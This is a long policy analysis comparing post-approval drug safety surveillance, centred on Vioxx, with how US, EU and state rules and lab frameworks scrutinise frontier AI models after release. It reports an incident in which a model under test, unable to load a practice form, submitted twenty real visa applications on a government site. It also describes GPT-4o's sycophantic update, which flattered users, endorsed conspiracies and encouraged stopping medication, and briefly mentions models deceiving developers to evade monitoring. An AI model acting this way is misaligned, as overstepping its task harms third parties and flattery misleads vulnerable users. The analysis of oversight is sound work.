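This is roughly what happened with rofecoxib, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. It damaged the stomach less than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as naproxen.

The first clear warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial in about 8,000 patients that Merck ran to confirm the stomach benefit. Patients on a high dose of rofecoxib had five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen. But the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, and Merck favored the second explanation.

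In April 2002 the FDA had Merck add precautions about heart risks to the package insert. In *Failing the Public Health*, the cardiologist Eric Topol calls this the agency's only significant action. Quarterly reporting on the drug would normally have ended the following month.

David Graham of the FDA and colleagues then looked for an answer in the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health organisation with more than 6 million members in California. Their study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), followed 1.4 million people who had taken anti-inflammatory drugs between 1999 and 2001, of whom 8,143 had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. They matched each of these patients with up to four similar people who had had neither, then compared which drugs the two groups had been taking.

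Current users of rofecoxib had 59% higher odds of serious heart disease than users of celecoxib, a rival drug of the same type (95% interval 10% to 132%). At high doses the odds were 3.6 times as high (interval 1.3 to 10), but that figure is based on only ten cases and eight controls. Naproxen didn't protect the heart, so such an effect couldn't explain the VIGOR results. If anything, naproxen users did slightly worse than people who had stopped taking such drugs.

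Serious heart disease occurred at a rate of about 3.5 per 1,000 person-years in the Kaiser group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 59% increase on that rate, a trial before approval would have needed about 33,000 patients for a year, half of them on each drug. That is 22 times the total in the ICH guideline. More frequent periodic reports probably wouldn't have helped much either, because each case looked ordinary and the reports lacked a comparison group. The Kaiser records contained one by the end of 2001, but the study didn't appear until January 2005.

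Merck had already withdrawn rofecoxib, in September 2004, after its own trial showed double the risk of heart attack and stroke. The trial, in people without known heart disease, was testing whether the drug could prevent colon polyps. Topol put the excess at 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients.

### How many people were harmed

Estimates of the harm from rofecoxib differ several-fold, and two of the best known both come from Graham. In an internal memo that the FDA put online in November 2004, he estimated that the drug had contributed to 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths from 1999 to 2003 (PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004)). Two weeks later he told a Senate committee, in testimony that PBS broadcast, that between 88,000 and 139,000 Americans had been harmed. Of these, 30% to 40% had probably died, according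 to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

Much of the gap comes from the assumed risk. The excess harm is roughly

patient-years of use × ordinary rate of heart disease × (relative risk − 1)

The memo reported an early version of the Kaiser study, while the testimony used risk levels from Merck's own studies and trials. The last bracket, the relative risk minus one, is 0.59 for a relative risk of 1.59 and 4 for VIGOR's fivefold difference. With everything else equal, the higher value gives almost seven times as many victims. The estimates also covered somewhat different years and kinds of harm.

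FDA officials attacked Graham's work. Steven Galson, then acting head of the agency's drug center, called it "junk science", and Sandra Kweder, a deputy director in the office of new drugs, replied that the system worked very well. Galson also contacted editors at The Lancet while the journal was reviewing the study (Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA’s Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public*). The published paper corrected an error in how the memo had selected cases and controls, but still found that rofecoxib was more dangerous than celecoxib.

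The higher totals call for caution because they extend results from a few trials to a very different population, but even the lower one amounts to tens of thousands of people seriously harmed. About 20 million Americans took rofecoxib, so the estimates imply that it seriously harmed roughly between 1 in 700 and 1 in 140 of them. Few individual doctors would have noticed a risk of that size.

### What Congress added in 2007

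Graham told the senators that the FDA was "incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx". One reason was that before 2007 the agency could ask a company to change the label of an approved drug or run a new safety study, but in most cases had no legal power to order either. It could withdraw the drug, but few people wanted that for a medicine that helped millions. California's DMV was in a similar position with Cruise in 2023.

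The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 gave the agency intermediate powers. It can order a label change when it learns of a serious risk. It can also require a study, as a condition of approval or later, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018) explains. Before requiring a study, it has to find that adverse event reports and its own surveillance system won't provide the information it needs. For a drug already on sale, it must also have new safety information.

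For drugs with exceptional risks, the FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS. The simplest give patients a leaflet, while the strictest allow only trained prescribers or certified pharmacies to supply the drug. For many years, a program of this kind made prescriptions of clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells, conditional on regular blood tests. The FDA ended the program in 2025 after concluding that it was no longer necessary. A company normally has to assess its REMS by 18 months, three years and seven years, so the timing again depends on the calendar.

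The Act also required the FDA to build a system for searching health records, with data on 25 million patients by 2010 and 100 million by 2012. In the resulting system, Sentinel, insurers and health organisations keep their own records in a common format and answer the FDA's queries with summary results. Sentinel can count everyone who filled a prescription and everyone among them who later went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a doctor suspected the drug. Spontaneous reports lack both numbers. Sentinel's count also grows as more people use the drug, without any new duty on the company.

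Records of this kind have gaps. Graham and colleagues had to telephone a sample of patients to ask about smoking, family history and over-the-counter painkillers. Even the dose was uncertain, because some patients with 25 mg tablets were taking two a day and others were cutting 50 mg tablets in half. Four of the researchers went through the prescription histories by hand to work it out. Measuring exposure accurately took this much work even though it is easier for a drug than for most products.

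### The review at 10,000 patients

Section 915 of the same Act gave the regulator something close to an exposure-based duty. The FDA had to review the safety of each new drug 18 months after approval or after 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. FDA's *Postmarket Drug and Biologic Safety Evaluations* describes the purpose as finding new serious side effects, known side effects in unusual numbers, and other possible concerns once the general population was using the product. The agency published a summary of each review.

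The first batch of reviews turned up little. "We're not being surprised by anything we are seeing," an FDA official told the trade publication Pink Sheet (*New Drugs Get "Luck Of The Draw" In FDA's First Round*). In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act abolished the reviews and required the FDA to publish its best practices for drug surveillance instead.

The FDA welcomed the change, saying the reviews largely duplicated its existing work, used its staff inefficiently, and left too little room to focus on the drugs that most needed attention. It added that many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users, so they never received the review.

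That last problem came from the words "whichever came later". A drug for a rare disease might never reach 10,000 users, so its review could be put off forever, even though its trials had probably been unusually small. A very popular drug might reach 10,000 users in its first month, but its review would still wait for the 18-month mark. The user threshold could only delay a review. "Whichever came first" would have fixed both cases, though it would have made the FDA do some reviews with very little data.

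The rule also required only one review per drug. Once 10,000 people have used a drug, there is a 63% chance that a reaction affecting 1 in 10,000 has occurred at least once, compared with 14% in the trials. But a drug on its way to 10 million users would get no further review at 100,000 or a million. The failure of section 915 is a good argument against a single, badly placed threshold that repeats existing work, but it is weak evidence about whether repeated reviews at rising levels of use would be worthwhile.

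The FDA now varies its monitoring by product, paying closer attention to drugs that work in a new way, drugs whose effective dose is close to a harmful one, and drugs for children, pregnant women or the elderly. Under a later draft of its practices, staff would screen adverse event reports weekly for a new drug's first three years, according to the Pink Sheet. So the FDA has replaced a rule based partly on exposure with an approach based mostly on risk and time since approval.

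### Studies that companies finish late or never start

Approving a drug on limited evidence is easier to defend if the company will collect more afterwards, but companies have a mixed record of doing so. Woloshin and colleagues, in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2017, traced 614 post-approval studies attached to drugs that the FDA had approved in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, companies had finished just over half of the studies and had not started about a fifth.

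Accelerated approval has had the same trouble. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 of the 278 drug applications approved this way still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Many of the approvals were recent, so an incomplete trial was not necessarily late, but for 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date.

Incentives explain much of this. A company loses sales for every month a trial is late before approval, but a late trial after approval costs it almost nothing, and it could lose the product if the result is unfavorable. Recruitment also gets harder after approval, because patients who can get the drug from their own doctor have little reason to accept a 50% chance of a placebo.

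In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. The FDA has the most bargaining power just before approval, so that is a sensible time to make the company show that it has recruited patients and hospitals and can finish the trial after approval.

### Less evidence before approval

Recent FDA policy puts more weight on evidence gathered after approval. In November 2025 the agency's commissioner, Martin Makary, and the head of its biologics center, Vinay Prasad, described a "plausible mechanism pathway" in the New England Journal of Medicine. The pathway is mainly for treatments made for one patient or a handful, such as a gene therapy that corrects a single family's mutation. If the biology is well understood and several patients in a row improve, the company can seek approval without a conventional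 trial. After approval, it must keep collecting data on whether the benefit lasts and whether unexpected harms appear.

For diseases this rare, there is no realistic alternative, because a randomised trial of a treatment for six children is impossible and the children may die while they wait. But the evidence after approval will also be limited, because there will never be many patients. Companies will have to pool results across treatments that share the same technology.

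In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced a much broader change. By default the FDA would ask for one pivotal trial plus supporting evidence, instead of the traditional two trials. One good trial may well be enough to show that a drug works. But unless that trial is larger than before, fewer people will have taken the drug when it goes on sale, and regulators will have to find more of its side effects in the general public. Sentinel should have enough patients to do this for a widely used drug, but it can't replace the random assignment in a second trial, which lets researchers rule out the possibility that sicker people chose one drug over the other.

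### How far the comparison with AI goes

A drug's composition is fixed. A rofecoxib tablet from 2004 contained the same compound as one from 1999, so five years of reports all concerned the same product. AI developers replace their models every few months and adjust them in between. The median time to a drug's first safety event is 4.2 years, which is longer than most AI models stay on the market. If a fault in an AI model took that long to find, the model would usually have been retired by then, and nobody could be sure whether its successor had the same fault.

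This makes a schedule like the FDA's hard to copy. If the three-year period restarted with every new model, a developer would never reach the lighter phase. If it began with the developer's first product, today's most capable models would need only annual reports because the developer had been selling an older, weaker model for years.

Drugs also have prescribers, who decide whether a patient should take the drug, at what dose and with which other medicines, and often see what happens next. Doctors do prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, but a general-purpose chatbot has no approved purpose to depart from. There is usually nobody between the chatbot and the user who could enforce anything like a REMS.

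The prescriber also leaves a record, and that record made the Kaiser study possible. AI developers have better data on exposure than any drug company, since their servers can log every query, but they know much less about outcomes. If somebody follows bad medical advice from a chatbot and ends up in hospital, the hospital has a record of the illness and the developer has one of the conversation, but normally no one connects the two.

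The experience with rofecoxib is most relevant to harms that are already common. If heavy use of a chatbot raised the rate of depression by half, incident reports would probably miss it, because each case would look like any other case of depression. Detecting the increase would require comparing similar people who use the product more and less or, better still, running a randomized comparison. Technology companies already assign users at random to different versions of a product to see which they prefer. With the users' consent, a developer could follow such groups for several months and ask how they are.

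## Frontier AI duties tied to development and release

A drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new drug in the United States or the European Union, but the developer of a frontier AI model decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to sell. The leading companies have made promises about how they will decide, and some laws now require them to explain the decision and report what goes wrong later. Almost all of these duties depend on how a company trained a model or whether it has released it, and hardly any depend on how many people use it.

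### What developers have promised

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if it can't keep the risk below them. This makes development and release conditional on risk, but the company chooses the thresholds and judges whether the model has crossed them.

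The Seoul commitments still apply after release, since the signatories agreed to monitor how close a model is to a threshold and whether their safeguards still work. The commitments set no timetable for this monitoring and no deadline for reporting incidents. They also don't mention user numbers, but a company may define its thresholds partly by "deployment contexts", so it could set one that depends on how widely people use the model.

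Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on capability thresholds, but they differ in what prompts a new assessment once a model is on sale:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the third version from February 2026, relies largely on the calendar. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.
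- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, relies on changes. OpenAI reassesses a released model if it alters the conditions of deployment so much that its earlier reports no longer apply, for example by publishing the model's weights (its trained parameters).
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, requires a safety case before launch once a model reaches a critical capability level. The company revises the safety case afterwards if further testing or a new understanding of the threat calls for it.

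A fixed schedule seems a more reliable trigger than a product change, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour can shift during a single model's deployment. A company that waits until it deliberately changes its product could miss much of that variation. OpenAI could treat a hundredfold rise in users as a change in deployment conditions, but its framework doesn't require it to.

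Companies sometimes hold a model back. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026. But companies can also rewrite their own rules. In the version of its policy that introduced the regular risk reports, Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models.

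### Thirty days of government access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days.

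Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days end before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which is earlier than most summaries suggest. These partners include operators of critical infrastructure that get early access to strengthen their defences. The public may get the model later still, perhaps after the developer has changed it again. The order creates no duty for the period after release, and it expressly rules out using its provisions to set up mandatory licensing.

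Thirty days is probably long enough to find the capabilities the order targets, since one successful attack proves that a model has the capability, but it is far too short to measure rare failures in ordinary use. If officials sent a model 100,000 prompts a day for 30 days and saw no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in a million. A service that handles a billion prompts a day could still fail about 1,000 times a day at that rate.

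The administration finished the detailed framework in early August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Leading developers agreed to it at a White House meeting the next day. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration does not plan to publish it, and pieces together some of the contents from people familiar with the process:

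- It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but apparently defines neither of those conditions clearly.
- Companies should submit a model that is as close as possible to the version they will launch, not an early checkpoint.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.
- Several groups of officials run the review, with no single agency in charge.

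Asking for a nearly finished model makes the tests more relevant to what customers will get. It also means a company may have been using the model internally for months before any official sees it. The limit on employee access is therefore useful, but it applies only during the review.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall the weights after release. The omission may be because some open-weight models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to submit models voluntarily. Developers that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

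Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. That doesn't explain secrecy about who has to submit a model or what happens to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A voluntary process can work like a licensing regime if companies think refusal would bring trouble, but outsiders can't judge whether this one does while its terms are private.

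In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there was still no public definition of a covered model or criteria for trusted partners. Its main objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Their checks would add time to a process that has only 30 days, but they could review the test design without waiting for each new model.

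### A testing center without a director

The main civilian body for testing models is a small center in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

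On May 5, 2026, the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A trade report relayed by PixelMind AI says the companies agreed to supply versions with weaker safeguards and that testing would continue after public release. Weakening safeguards helps testers learn what a model could do if a user got around them. Continued testing would make these agreements the only part of federal policy that clearly provides for government evaluation after launch, though still at the companies' invitation.

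The center is poorly equipped to use that access. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director who started in April lasted only days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

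In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the agency's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politics could influence the agency's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. Either could be true, but it will be hard to tell which while the agency doesn't publish its results. The lack of published results is also a problem for continued testing after release, because customers can't act on faults they never hear about.

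### An accord and a reporting rule

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee read the results. These duties apply to the company rather than to any one model, so they don't start or stop at a release. They are very loosely worded, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised to. The accord suggests that Congress might eventually turn the steps into law. By November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

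The US government took a firmer line on AI incidents after an embarrassing one involving the State Department. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic told the government in October.

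The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then announced that developers must immediately disclose such incidents and repair any harm, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but Aydogan (2026) points out in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that its statement named no penalty for failing to disclose. The task force later put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents.

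Even so, the rule's reporting duty is worth keeping because an incident triggers it at any stage. The visa applications came from a model in testing, so a duty that began at release would have missed them. An incident-based duty also produces more reports as use grows, provided that companies notice the incidents and agree on what counts as one.

### Bills in Congress

Congress hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian federal framework. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development, according to *Reason* magazine's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban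 Would Criminalize Today's AI" (November 2026). A pause on development is the strictest stage-based rule because it applies before there is anything to release.

Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, unless it passes them first. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to be much more active. It thinks lawmakers will ask how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. It also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to make sure these match what they tell regulators. Even when there is no penalty for breaking a commitment, a company can get into trouble for misdescribing how it meets it.

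The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal that Congress write state rules such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law, then bar states from adding their own. This would spare companies from complying with several slightly different laws. It would also lock in the current design nationwide, so if the federal law had no duties that grow with use, no state could experiment with them.

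### The EU's rules before and after release

The European Union's AI Act (2024) emphasizes the period after release more than any American law does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

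These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The compute threshold doesn't depend on how much people use a model, but the Commission can consider user numbers when it decides whether to designate a model that falls below the threshold.

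The Act leaves most of the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Before release, a signatory completes a full risk assessment and explains in a report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

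After release, signatories must monitor how the model behaves in use and take account of incidents. They must update the report if they have reason to think its conclusion no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, but they can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed. A model that has gained ten times as many users but is otherwise the same could therefore qualify for the exemption. The exemption makes more sense for a risk that depends on what one malicious user can do with the model than for a harm that rises with every additional user.

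The Code comes close to an exposure-based duty only in its provision for quicker tests between full assessments. Developers run these tests at "trigger points" that they choose themselves, and the Code's examples include elapsed time, training compute, user access and inference compute. A developer could therefore decide to retest a model each time its use doubles, but it could also satisfy the Code with a fixed schedule.

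Reporting deadlines for serious incidents depend on severity. A signatory must first report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen model weights within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The deadlines for first reports start when the company learns that its model may have been involved. For a death, that could be long afterwards, because the hospital and the developer each hold only part of the record.

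### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is covered in the EU but not in California, even if most of its users are Californian.

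A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. By the time it releases a new model, or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must also publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses, a summary of the developer's catastrophic risk assessment, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Because the developer's own framework defines when a modification is substantial, a developer that changes its model in many small steps might rarely need a new report.

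All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's definition is narrow and includes loss of control of a model or theft of its weights if somebody is killed or injured, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Anthropic's 20 visa applications hurt nobody, so they probably wouldn't qualify unless the model had also deceived the company in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

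SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes even more, because it requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 serious injuries in 1,000 separate conversations, those injuries would not count as a catastrophe under the law. Harms of this kind grow most directly with the number of users. The legislature meant the law for a different problem, so the incident reports will contain little information about everyday use.

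SB 53 also requires the safety framework to cover risks from internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's controls. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't require such regular reporting for a model that millions of people are using.

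New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. The ban was the closest either state came to a legal barrier to release, though the developer would still have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable.

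The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires a published framework that covers internal use, and a report with each release. The main difference is that companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. The shorter deadline is useful if the office can act on an early warning, for example by alerting other developers whose models may have the same weakness. If the office only files the reports, it makes more sense to give companies extra time to write better ones.

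### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually seen a model for a short time before its launch, but Anthropic and OpenAI have now agreed to more continuous access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

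OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Someone who works inside a company for months can see decisions that a launch review would miss, such as how staff use an unreleased model or what they do with a warning that arrives after launch. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas the assessors are there at the company's invitation. Neither announcement ties the number of assessors to how much the models are used. Six people may be plenty to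 examine how a company makes decisions, but they can review only a tiny sample of what its customers do.

### Is scrutiny lightest after release?

Critics of AI policy often claim that it is. The table sets out what each arrangement requires.

| Instrument | Trigger | Before release | After release | Does it grow with use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Developing or deploying a frontier model | Risk assessment against the company's thresholds | Monitoring, with no timetable | No |
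| Anthropic's policy | A new model or the passage of time | Assessment of dangerous capabilities | Risk report every three to six months | No |
| OpenAI's framework | A new model or a major change | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | New assessment after a major change | Not explicitly |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A capability level | Safety case | Revision as tests and threats change | No |
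| Executive Order 14409 | NSA designation and the company's consent | Up to 30 days of government access | Nothing | No |
| September accord | The company's signature | Internal controls and an outside audit | The same | No |
| October reporting rule | An incident | Immediate disclosure | Immediate disclosure | Only the number of reports |
| EU AI Act and Code | 10^25 training operations | Full risk assessment and report | Monitoring, incident reports and regular updates | The number of reports, and quick tests if the developer chooses |
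| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for most duties | Framework and transparency report | Incident reports within 15 days, yearly review of the framework | Only the number of reports |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations plus revenue | Framework and release report | Incident reports within 72 hours | Only the number of reports |
| Embedded assessors | Agreement with the company | Continuing access | Continuing access | No |

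Few of these duties lapse at release. The clearest exception is the government's access under Executive Order 14409, which ends before the public gets the model. Companies also finish their transparency reporting in California and New York once they publish the reports, unless they substantially modify the model. None of these duties resembles the disengagement reports that driverless-car companies in California could stop sending at deployment.

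Many more duties continue at a fixed level. European developers must monitor a model for as long as they sell it, and incident reporting in California has no end date. By a simple count, at least as many legal duties now apply after release as before it. The claim that scrutiny is lightest after release is therefore wrong about European law, doubtful about Californian law, and right about federal policy, where the order provides for government access before release and requires nothing later.

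A count of duties doesn't measure effort, though. A developer could have a hundred people testing a model in the month before launch and five watching it a year later, and still comply with every rule in the table if the five did their job. Researchers have also given more attention to the earlier stages. Ziosi and colleagues survey the open problems in managing frontier AI risks from planning through to mitigation, but leave monitoring and review for a possible later edition to keep the paper manageable.

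The claim also depends on scrutiny before release being heavy, and in law that scrutiny is mostly self-assessment. No American or European official has to approve a model before it goes on sale, and the only government review in the United States is optional. A drug regulator can ask for fewer reports as a medicine gets older partly because the company had to prove the medicine safe and effective at the start. AI developers haven't had to meet a similar requirement, so there is less reason to ask less of them after release.

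The most important omissions are duties that nobody has imposed at any stage. No instrument in the table sets a level of use at which a developer must pass a new review. None requires the kind of study that revealed rofecoxib's harms, which would check whether heavy users come to harm. Neither state law requires a developer to report how many people use its model or how many queries it answers.

Without those figures, incident reports have the same weakness as robotaxi crash reports without mileage. If a developer's reports double from one year to the next, the Office of Emergency Services can't tell whether the developer's models became more dangerous or people just used them more. The developer could easily supply the figures, since it has to track queries to bill customers and plan computing capacity. It could do so in confidence if it didn't want competitors to know them.

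## AI harms that became visible in wide use

Developers sometimes discover a harm only after a model has millions of users, but they don't always need that many users to find it. Some faults are too rare to appear in any practical test, which is a good reason to keep monitoring models after release. Others are common, but developers missed them because they weren't measuring the right thing or didn't act on information they could easily have obtained.

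### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Dai, Raji and colleagues report in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that users posted examples of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication.

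OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's skills, such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff had also chatted with the model to judge how it felt to use. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with those of everyone else.

The automated test results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company decided to release the new version based on the positive test results, despite the unease of a few testers.

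The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward signal in training. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

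OpenAI's tests probably missed the model's flattery because of what they measured, not because they were too small. Ordinary users noticed it within days, in many kinds of conversation, so a few hundred test conversations would probably have revealed it if OpenAI had scored them for flattery. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery.

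OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. No drug company could recall a pill that quickly from 500 million people, the number who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

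OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to testers' impressions and planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers. It hadn't publicized this update because it expected the effects to be minor, so it also promised to announce subtle updates. A similar misjudgment could weaken a law like SB 53, which lets developers define which modifications are big enough to report.

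### Harms that nobody was looking for

Sycophancy was easy to spot and joke about, so examples spread quickly on social media. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit posts from about the same time, which described people in severe mental health crises after ChatGPT appeared to encourage "spiritual delusions". Many of these crises had been going on for weeks, so the April update can't have been the only cause. OpenAI made no comparable public response to these crises.

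OpenAI had received other warnings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025 the company's leaders received a surge of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, according to the version of the article in Khaleej Times. They weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company still couldn't see the scale of the problem, even though hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT.

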